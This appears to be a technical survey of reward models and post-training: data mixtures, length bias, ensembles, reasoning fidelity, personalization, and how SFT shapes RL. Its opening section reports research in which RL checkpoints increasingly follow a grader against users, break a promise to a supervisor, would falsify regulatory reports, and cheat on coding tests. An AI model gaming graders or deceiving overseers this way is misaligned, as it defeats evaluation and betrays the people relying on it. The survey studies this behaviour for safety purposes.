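The policies in the 2022 experiments could exploit the reward model's errors only by happening to produce responses it overrated. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Newer models can reason about how a grader will score them, so researchers can now test whether RL teaches a model to do what its grader rewards even when users or developers want something else.

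Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos, which described the grader as preferring one coding style and the users or developers as preferring the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

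grader gap = (rate of style f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference. Describing only that preference wouldn't work, because the model might infer that users share it.

The team applied this test to four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favor grew during the run when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

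The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
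| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, but much less honest when they didn't. An evaluation that appeared to reward honesty could therefore make the late checkpoint look like the better model. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap on one style choice was 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. It was 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Both gaps increased, as expected, and Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss-120b model had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

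The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the synthetic documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Those documents described automated graders for coding, so the results don't show how strong the effect would be with a learned reward model for open-ended answers. Still, the results suggest that a gold reward can miss a policy that has learned to follow its grader and would behave differently under another one. If the reward model and the gold reward agree throughout training, the curves show no overoptimization even when this has happened.

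## Which data and training choices produce a better reward model?

In controlled comparisons, the base model and the mix of preference data usually affect a reward model's accuracy more than extra passes over the same data do. Larger reward models are also harder for a policy to exploit, and several newer designs are meant to make small ones equally robust. Developers also have to choose whose preferences the training data represent.

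### Base model and data mixture

The team behind *RewardBench 2* trained 120 Bradley–Terry reward models to find out what raises scores on the benchmark. They used two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs from a wide range of prompts and models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs that its developers selected from existing datasets. The table gives the average benchmark score of the best reward model for each combination:

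| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

Training on both collections beat training on either alone in every case the team tested, probably because the model learns different skills from each. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base, the Tulu data gave scores of 74.3 on Factuality and 71.3 on Focus, while the Skywork data gave 62.9 and 93.7. The combination kept most of both strengths (73.3 and 88.9). Training on only part of a collection lowered the scores. About 60% of Qwen's unusually large gain of 8.8 points came from the Ties domain, where the score rose from 56.0 to 87.6, so the gain is less general than it looks.

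The base model matters about as much as the data. With both collections, a reward model built on the raw pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, compared with 72.8 for one built on the Instruct version. On math, the base model seemed to matter more than the data. The reward model built on the 7B Qwen model, which is good at math, scored 71.6, above both 70B models (67.8 and 69.9), but its lead over the better one was only three of the 183 math prompts. With the Tulu data alone, the Qwen model scored 64.5, barely above the 8B Llama model's 63.9.

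Small differences in the table may be noise, since each figure is the best of several runs, and runs with the same listed settings differed by about one point. A high-scoring base model also isn't necessarily the right choice for PPO, where it helps if the reward model and the policy share a lineage (covered in the next section).

### Curating preference pairs

Better data can make up for a smaller model. Skywork's first reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.1 on RewardBench 2. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1 at the same size and 74.7 with only 3 billion parameters. The developers say they scaled up data curation by having people and AI work together. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of careful selection from the effect of more data.

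Curation can also keep a reward model from relying on shortcuts, such as favoring the style of stronger language models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a training recipe from NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added pairs in which the weaker of two models gave the better response. They had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic. A stronger model answered the rewritten prompt, and a weaker one answered the original. They labeled the weaker model's answer as the better response to the original prompt, because the stronger model had answered a different one.

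The team also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work, possibly because deliberate errors are too easy to spot. *RewardBench 2* found, while building its Factuality test, that reward models had more trouble detecting natural errors than errors a model had made on instruction.

### How many epochs to train

Developers have usually trained reward models for a single epoch, or pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The *RewardBench 2* experiments show that a second epoch can help, depending on the learning rate:

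| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

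At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch raised the score by about three points on the Tulu data with the Tulu base model. The other gains were about the size of the noise. At the highest learning rate, every extra epoch lowered the score. Wang and colleagues got their best results from one epoch, with 82,000 pairs and a learning rate of 0.000002. Their reward model was about nine times as large, so it may have needed fewer passes to learn the same data.

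Overtraining the reward model hurt best-of-N sampling more than PPO. At the highest learning rate, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the average test result from 51.5 to 48.0 with best-of-16, but only from 60.7 to 60.2 with PPO.

### Reward model size and length bias

Larger reward models usually rank responses more accurately. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, and accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 95.2% at 72 billion. A 72B model that had already trained on 15 million preference examples did better early in training, but the ordinary 72B model eventually overtook it, scoring 95.2% against 94.1%.

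The team used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

Judges on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, can also favor long or heavily formatted answers, so the team reported scores with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for these features. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored substantially lower under style control, while the policy trained with the 72B model had the best style-controlled score. That policy also scored about 3 percentage points higher on AIME25, a set of competition math problems. Coding benchmark scores differed by less than 1 point.

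This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of size. All the runs used a recipe with no KL penalty and no limit on extreme rewards, which suited the 72B model. In separate runs with the 7B reward model, the team added safeguards to the training:

| Safeguards with the 7B reward model | Steps to best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
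| KL penalty, loss averaged per response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The safeguards let training continue almost three times as long before it collapsed. But the last safeguard raised the unadjusted ArenaHard score while the style-controlled score fell slightly, which suggests that the extra training mostly changed style. With the 72B reward model, leaving out all three safeguards gave similar or slightly better results.

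### A sparse reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tried to reduce length bias without using a larger model. A standard reward model multiplies thousands of internal features by positive or negative weights and adds up the results. Any feature that helps predict the labels can influence the score, including length. Their model instead computes

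r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in this response, and each Φ is the weight of that factor across all responses. Neither can be negative. Training rewards correct predictions of the labels but penalizes θs and Φs for departing from a starting assumption that most of them are close to zero. A factor therefore keeps a large weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

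Suppose one factor tracks accuracy and another tracks length. A short correct response has θ values of 2 and 1, and a long incorrect one has 1 and 4. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the incorrect response scores higher, 3.0 to 2.5. If training shrinks the length weight to 0.05, the correct one scores higher, 2.05 to 1.2. In practice, the factors have no labels, so researchers have to infer what each one represents.

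The method is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each θ and Φ instead of a single value. Ambiguous labels can then leave the model uncertain, so it is less likely to be overconfident about a few noisy comparisons.

Duan and colleagues tested their method on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the incorrect responses are longer and more elaborately formatted than the correct ones. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for theirs, both based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on the whole of RM-Bench rose only from 57.3% to 60.4%, so removing most of the length bias didn't make the model good at judging content. The method helped more when data were scarce. On RewardBench, a model trained with it on 1,000 examples matched a standard model trained on 20,000.

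The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. The team used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. The averages below come from the individual benchmark results, because the published averages for the baselines don't match them:

| Policy | Before PPO | Standard reward model | Bayesian reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
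| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |

Most of the first policy's gain comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where its accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on general instructions probably didn't teach it that many facts, so it may mainly have learned to answer in the expected format. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained policy's answers 51% of the time and the original's 31%.

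The sparsity penalty also does not depend on whether a predictive factor reflects real quality. If annotators consistently favor long answers, length predicts many labels and can keep a large weight.

### What ensembles add

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by averaging them, which cancels some of their individual errors. Duan and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single standard reward model on four test sets, using two base models and two amounts of training data. The ensemble was more accurate in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points. It was less accurate in the other two, by 1.2 and 2.5 points, both with the larger training set.

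Averaging helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If each of k models has errors with variance s², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the average has an error variance of

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging the scores of four reward models reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 85% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Models that share a base model and training data are likely to have correlated errors. If all four overrate long answers, their average does too, and their agreement makes the mistake look more trustworthy. Scoring every response with several models also takes more computation, which a developer may do better to use on one larger model.

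### Checking the reasons for a judgment

A generative reward model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as choosing a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose written reasons don't match a reference explanation. They also define a stricter alternative to ranking accuracy:

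fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

This is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right.

For these measures, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each labeled pair. It then identified the decisive points in that explanation, such as a calculation error, and checked whether the reward model's explanation mentioned them.

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had similar accuracies, 74.1% and 74.7%, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. But by this measure, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts were based on wrong reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. When Lai and colleagues used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward score rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

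R-Align, their training method, gives a generative reward model a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and a second model approves its reasons. The usual method checks only the verdict. The table compares the two on HelpSteer3, starting from Qwen3-14B. The last column gives the resulting policy's average over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before RLHF:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy average |
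|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the verdicts slightly more accurate but the reasons worse. Training on verdicts and reasons together improved both and produced the best policy. The 8-billion-parameter version also had the best average, but with exceptions. For example, its policy's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 32.0 before RLHF to 26.9.

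Across the seven reward models in the study, fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlated with the policy average at 0.947, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. This gap depends heavily on one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published results give correlations of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is therefore useful for catching a reward model with ordinary accuracy and unusually poor reasons, but there is little evidence that it works much better than accuracy in general.

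Fidelity also depends on Gemini, which writes the reference explanations and checks the answers against them. An answer that gives a different but valid reason can fail the check. The reasons a model writes may also differ from what determined its verdict.

Another way to control the judge's reasons is to write a rubric in advance, so that it applies fixed criteria instead of choosing its own. Rubrics don't prevent overoptimization, however, as the medical experiment described earlier showed.

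### Scoring several responses together

A standard reward model scores one response at a time. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built one that scores all N responses to a prompt in a single pass. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Plackett–Luce formula, given earlier, assigns to the best response. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike a standard reward model, this one can compare the responses as it scores them. It can compare each response only with the ones before it, so the team shuffled their order during training to prevent a bias toward particular positions.

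They tested scoring responses together on models that answer questions about images and videos. Compared with scoring responses separately using the same training data, this raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% with Molmo2-4B as the base model, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with Qwen3-VL-4B. With Qwen, separate scoring was still better on three of the six benchmarks. Scoring four responses together was also up to 3.9 times as fast for video, because the model processed the video only once.

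In GRPO training of Molmo2-4B, joint scoring raised the policy's win rate on WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, from 54.6% to 60.2%. Separate scoring raised it only to 55.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to direct comparison between responses. But they ran this test only with Molmo, where separate scoring was much less accurate than joint scoring, so joint scoring's greater accuracy could also explain the difference.

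A response's score can now change with the other responses in its group. This suits GRPO, which compares responses only within a group, but it makes the scores less suitable for filtering data across prompts.

Asking an ordinary language model to rank several responses at once is much less reliable than scoring them with a good scalar reward model. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) rephrased each prompt without changing its meaning and checked whether the ranking of four responses stayed the same across three versions of the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same ranking only 1.6% of the time, and a 235-billion-parameter one 16% of the time. The most accurate scalar reward model did so 58% of the time.

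### Whose preferences the data represent

Most preference datasets pool labels from many people, and the reward model learns a single score for each response. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the short answer scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives the short answer 98% of the time. The reward model fits the 60/40 split exactly, but the policy almost always gives 40% of users the answer they like less.

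Users can help by saying what they want, but reward models often fail to take this into account. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li had language models write four responses in different styles and a prompt to suit each one. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. The best model picked the matching response only 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best scalar reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, reached 49.2%, although it had scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2. Results may differ with prompts from real users, and the study didn't test whether higher scores lead to better policies.

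Users often leave their preferences unstated. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 2,830 questions from real users, each paired with a rubric of what that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated the responses that followed the rubric 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the others 1.4 to 1.5. Both kinds scored high on accuracy and general helpfulness, though the responses that avoided the rubric scored slightly lower.

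Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.9%, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the responses. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored between 66.6% and 71.9%. By default, the models didn't see the user's history, so they had little basis for predicting individual tastes. Ma and colleagues think the models beat chance because personal wishes partly overlap with what most people want.

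Adding the user's history to the input made standard reward models less accurate, because they hadn't learned to use it. Reward models designed for personalization did no better overall, with accuracies between 49% and 68%. However, most of these methods are designed for several examples per user, and the benchmark has only one question from each. A developer who wants personalized rewards therefore probably needs training data that link each user's history to that user's choices.

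## How does supervised fine-tuning affect the reward model and the RL stage?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) determines which responses a policy is likely to write when reinforcement learning (RL) begins, and a reward model helps only if it distinguishes well between those responses. The best reward model for one SFT model may therefore be a poor choice for another. The SFT model with the highest test score isn't always the best starting point for RL, especially if its responses have become too similar to one another.

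### How SFT shapes the later stages

RL starts from the SFT model, and policy gradient methods learn only from sampled responses. If SFT has made a good response very rare, the policy may never sample it during training.

The SFT model often also supplies the labeled responses and initial weights for the reward model, which inherits its strengths and weaknesses. *RewardBench 2* compared reward models built on successive stages of Tulu 3 8B, all trained on the same preference data. The reward model built on the final RL stage scored higher on Factuality than the one built on the SFT stage (76.4 versus 73.3) but lower on Safety (86.4 versus 89.8). The Tulu models themselves had also improved in factuality and declined in safety between those stages.

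The KL penalty in RL also measures distance from the SFT model. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a response that SFT has made 100 times less likely needs a score β · log 100 higher to compensate, which is 0.46 points when β is 0.1.

The choice of SFT data can change how well a reward model separates the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on either AlpacaFarm or the preferred responses in their UltraFeedback preference data. They then trained a reward model from each SFT model, using only UltraFeedback's original response pairs. The reward variance was 0.374 after SFT on AlpacaFarm and 0.746 after SFT on UltraFeedback, although on-policy accuracy was almost the same (55.3% and 56.7%). SFT on UltraFeedback had made the policy's responses more like those in the reward model's training data.

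### When two reward models swap places

Theorem 3 in Razin et al. shows that the better of two reward models can become the worse one when the starting policy changes. Suppose A and B are two good responses to a prompt. Reward model R_A scores A as 1 and every other response as −1, while R_B scores B as 1 and every other response as −1.

If a policy writes A 20% of the time and B 0.01%, the reward variance is 0.64 with R_A but 0.0004 with R_B. The minimum training time is then 40 times as long with R_B, by the square-root bound for tabular policies. If the policy instead writes B 20% of the time and A 0.01%, R_B has the advantage.

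The theorem covers every policy that gives A at least some fixed probability c and B at most 1/T², for any T ≥ 1. If the KL penalty isn't too strong, training with R_A achieves the desired gain in true quality in a time that doesn't depend on T. With R_B, the time needed is at least proportional to T, so R_B can be arbitrarily slower than R_A. If the policy instead gives B at least probability c and A at most 1/T², the results for R_A and R_B are swapped.

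All the policies in the theorem start with the same average true quality, so a better starting policy can't explain the difference. If A and B are equally good, R_A and R_B also have the same ranking accuracy over all pairs of responses. A developer would have to look at the policy's own responses to choose between R_A and R_B.

Like Theorem 2, this result assumes a tabular policy. It also uses two extreme reward models built for the proof, so it doesn't show how often real reward models change in ranking.

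### Four public reward models and six policies

Razin and colleagues looked for such swaps with the four public reward models from their GRPO runs. This time they used each one to train six policies with RLOO for a single pass through the prompts, three times per combination. Four of the policies were Pythia and Llama-3.2 models that the team had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and two were Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 models. The table gives the average gain in gold reward, with the original RewardBench scores in the first row:

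| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
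| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

A different reward model worked best for each of the three smaller policies, though for Pythia-1B the best model's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The ranking changed most clearly between the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain for the version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback and the smallest for Meta's version.

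Reward variance explains only some of this. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a higher variance than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on the UltraFeedback version (0.600 against 0.562) and a lower one on Meta's version (0.299 against 0.323). But for Pythia-1B, as with GRPO, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain.

GRM-Llama-3.2-3B ranked first with all three larger policies, although its lead with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was within the noise. It also had the highest RewardBench score. A generally strong reward model can therefore suit several policies. It is still worth checking whether a different policy changes which reward model works best, though it won't always.

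### Lineage and training prompts in PPO

*RewardBench 2* ran PPO from the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models, using prompts from the Tulu preference data and a KL coefficient of 0.05. It tried several hyperparameter settings and reported the best checkpoint's average over nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO |
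|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT or RL | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, deliberately weak models | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score didn't lead to a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. That policy slightly outperformed Tulu 3 8B DPO, which averaged 60.3 and which Tulu's developers trained on the same preference data. The benchmark did identify the reward models that were too weak to use, some of which the team trained on flipped labels.

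The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores led to some of the worst policies. These reward models came from a different lineage, meaning the chain of base model and fine-tuning stages a model descends from. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so only their post-training differs. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT led to a policy that averaged 60.4, while two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led to policies that averaged 54.5 and 55.8.

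The reward model and the policy don't need to start from the same checkpoint. Two of the nine successful reward models came from the final RL stage of Tulu 3 8B, and their policies averaged 59.8 and 59.9.

It's unclear why a different lineage hurt. The gap remained when the team repeated the runs with a lower KL coefficient. One possible cause is that reward models tend to favor responses from related models. When the team compared rankings of eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, reward models ranked responses from their own base model or lineage somewhat higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model may therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama-like responses without making its answers more correct.

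A reward model can still improve a policy that doesn't share its lineage. None of the four public reward models tested by Razin and colleagues descended from Pythia, but all four improved the Pythia policies. The experiment measured quality with a gold reward model, which may be less strict than tests with checkable answers.

The two reward models trained only on Skywork data also produced weaker policies. *RewardBench 2* attributes this to a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO. But the Tulu preference data also include responses written by the starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, while the Skywork data were selected from existing datasets. The advantage of the Tulu data could therefore come from responses, as well as prompts, that resemble those the reward model scores during PPO.

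### Reusing the recipe instead of the checkpoint

*RewardBench 2* advises developers who use PPO to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself. This means training a new reward model from a checkpoint in the policy's own lineage, using the high-scoring model's preference data and settings.

In the PPO experiment, the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on both preference collections. Training Tulu 3 8B SFT on the same data with the same settings gave a reward model that scored 4.6 points lower on the benchmark but led to a policy that was 5.9 points better.

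For best-of-N sampling, downloading the high-scoring checkpoint is still reasonable. Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones were the best at choosing among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, even though using them for PPO did not improve that model much.

The advice is based on only one policy and three reward models from another lineage. All the reward models tested shared the policy's tokenizer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with one from an entirely different family.

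### Does a better SFT score lead to a better final model?

Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint that scores highest on their tests and start RL from there. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works on math problems with verifiable rewards. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on many selections of worked solutions, then trained each model with GRPO and no KL penalty. They ran RL at least four times per SFT recipe and used the best result. Their main measure was average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

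For Llama and Mistral, SFT models with higher scores usually did better after RL too, but there were clear exceptions:

- **Repeated data.** Mistral's SFT score kept rising through four epochs on the same examples, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. In one comparison with Llama, SFT on more varied, unrepeated examples gave a score 5 points lower before RL and about 6 points higher after it.
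- **Short solutions.** Training on the shortest worked solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection, but led to lower scores after RL. Short solutions were closer to what the models already wrote, so they were easier to imitate and taught less.
- **Qwen3-4B-Base.** SFT made this model much better before RL, but most SFT recipes left it no better, or even worse, after RL than if RL had started from the base model. The exceptions included long solutions in the SFT data.

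Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. The problems came from treating a rising SFT score as a reason to keep repeating the data.

### Predicting which SFT model will do best after RL

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. The first is the loss on held-out examples, which is high when the SFT model assigns low probability to worked solutions it hasn't seen. After too many epochs, this loss rises even as accuracy improves, because the model becomes overconfident in a narrow set of solutions.

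The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, an unbiased estimate for any k up to n is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 4 correct attempts out of 256, Pass@1 is 1.6% but Pass@64 is about 69%.

Pass@64 is informative because GRPO needs a mix of right and wrong answers to the same problem. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first model has a higher Pass@1 (50% against 40%), but its reward variance is zero on every problem, so GRPO can't improve it. The second model has a variance of 0.24 on every problem and a Pass@64 of almost 100%.

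The table gives the Spearman correlation between the ranking predicted by each measure and the actual ranking after RL:

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
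| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The held-out loss has no entry in the last two rows because it can be compared only between models trained on examples from the same source. When the number of examples and epochs varied, it explained 79% of the variation in Mistral's actual scores, compared with 57% for Pass@64 and 29% for SFT accuracy.

Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any SFT model that has both lower accuracy and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by Pass@64. This requires no RL runs, although generating that many samples takes a lot of compute when answers are long. The evidence comes from only 10 to 17 SFT models per setting, and the numerical comparison excludes Qwen because its scores after RL varied too little.

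### Keeping the policy's responses varied

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical link between SFT and RL that helps explain why too much SFT reduces the variety of responses. The SFT update is the same as a policy gradient update in which the example response gets a reward of 1/π(y|x) and every other response gets 0. If the policy would write the example 1% of the time, the reward is 100. Other answers get 0 even if they are just as good, so SFT does nothing to preserve them.

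Researchers often track variety with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 0.69 nats, but if one has a 99% probability, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to keep entropy from collapsing in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* by borrowing PPO's limit on each update. Their method compares each example token's probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model, and stops increasing it once it has risen by 28%. A token that starts at 10% can reach about 12.8% until the copy is updated, whereas ordinary SFT would keep pushing it toward 100%.

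The team fine-tuned two models on long worked solutions to math problems, then trained them with a variant of GRPO on other math problems. The table gives average scores on six math benchmarks and seven benchmarks of other abilities:

| Model and SFT method | Math after SFT | Math after RL | Other after SFT | Other after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 48.0 | 52.4 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
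| Qwen2.5-7B, proximal | 47.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, standard | 36.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, proximal | 35.9 | 41.8 | 59.3 | 62.0 |

With both models, proximal SFT gave a slightly lower math score than standard SFT before RL and a slightly higher one afterward. Entropy also stayed higher throughout RL. But the final advantage was only about one point, and the Qwen model trained for 1,300 steps with proximal SFT and 700 with standard SFT, so higher entropy may not be the only cause.

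The difference in other abilities is larger and comes mostly from instruction following. Standard SFT cut the Llama model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 78.1 to 33.5, and RL on math left it at 31.9. With proximal SFT, the score was 69.8 before RL and 71.0 after it. RL didn't restore the ability lost during SFT, probably because the math rewards didn't encourage instruction following.

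### What SFT has to teach before RL can help

Too little SFT can also be a problem, because RL can't reinforce a solution that the policy never finds. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied what a model must know before RL, using questions about invented biographies that required combining a memorized fact with a new fact given in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner. The model has to remember who the partner is and what they do.

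After SFT directly on these combined questions, which require both memory and the prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 90% on familiar question patterns but only 18% on questions with a type of relationship absent from its training questions. Another copy learned the two skills separately, by answering some questions from memory and others from the prompt. It scored 35% on combined questions with familiar patterns and 24% on those with new types of relationship.

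The team then trained both kinds of model on combined questions with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. The model that had learned the skills separately improved greatly, while the one that had started with combined questions gained almost nothing. On new relationships, training on separate skills followed by RL worked better for every data split tested. On familiar patterns, SFT on combined questions did slightly better when SFT used more than 70% of the data.

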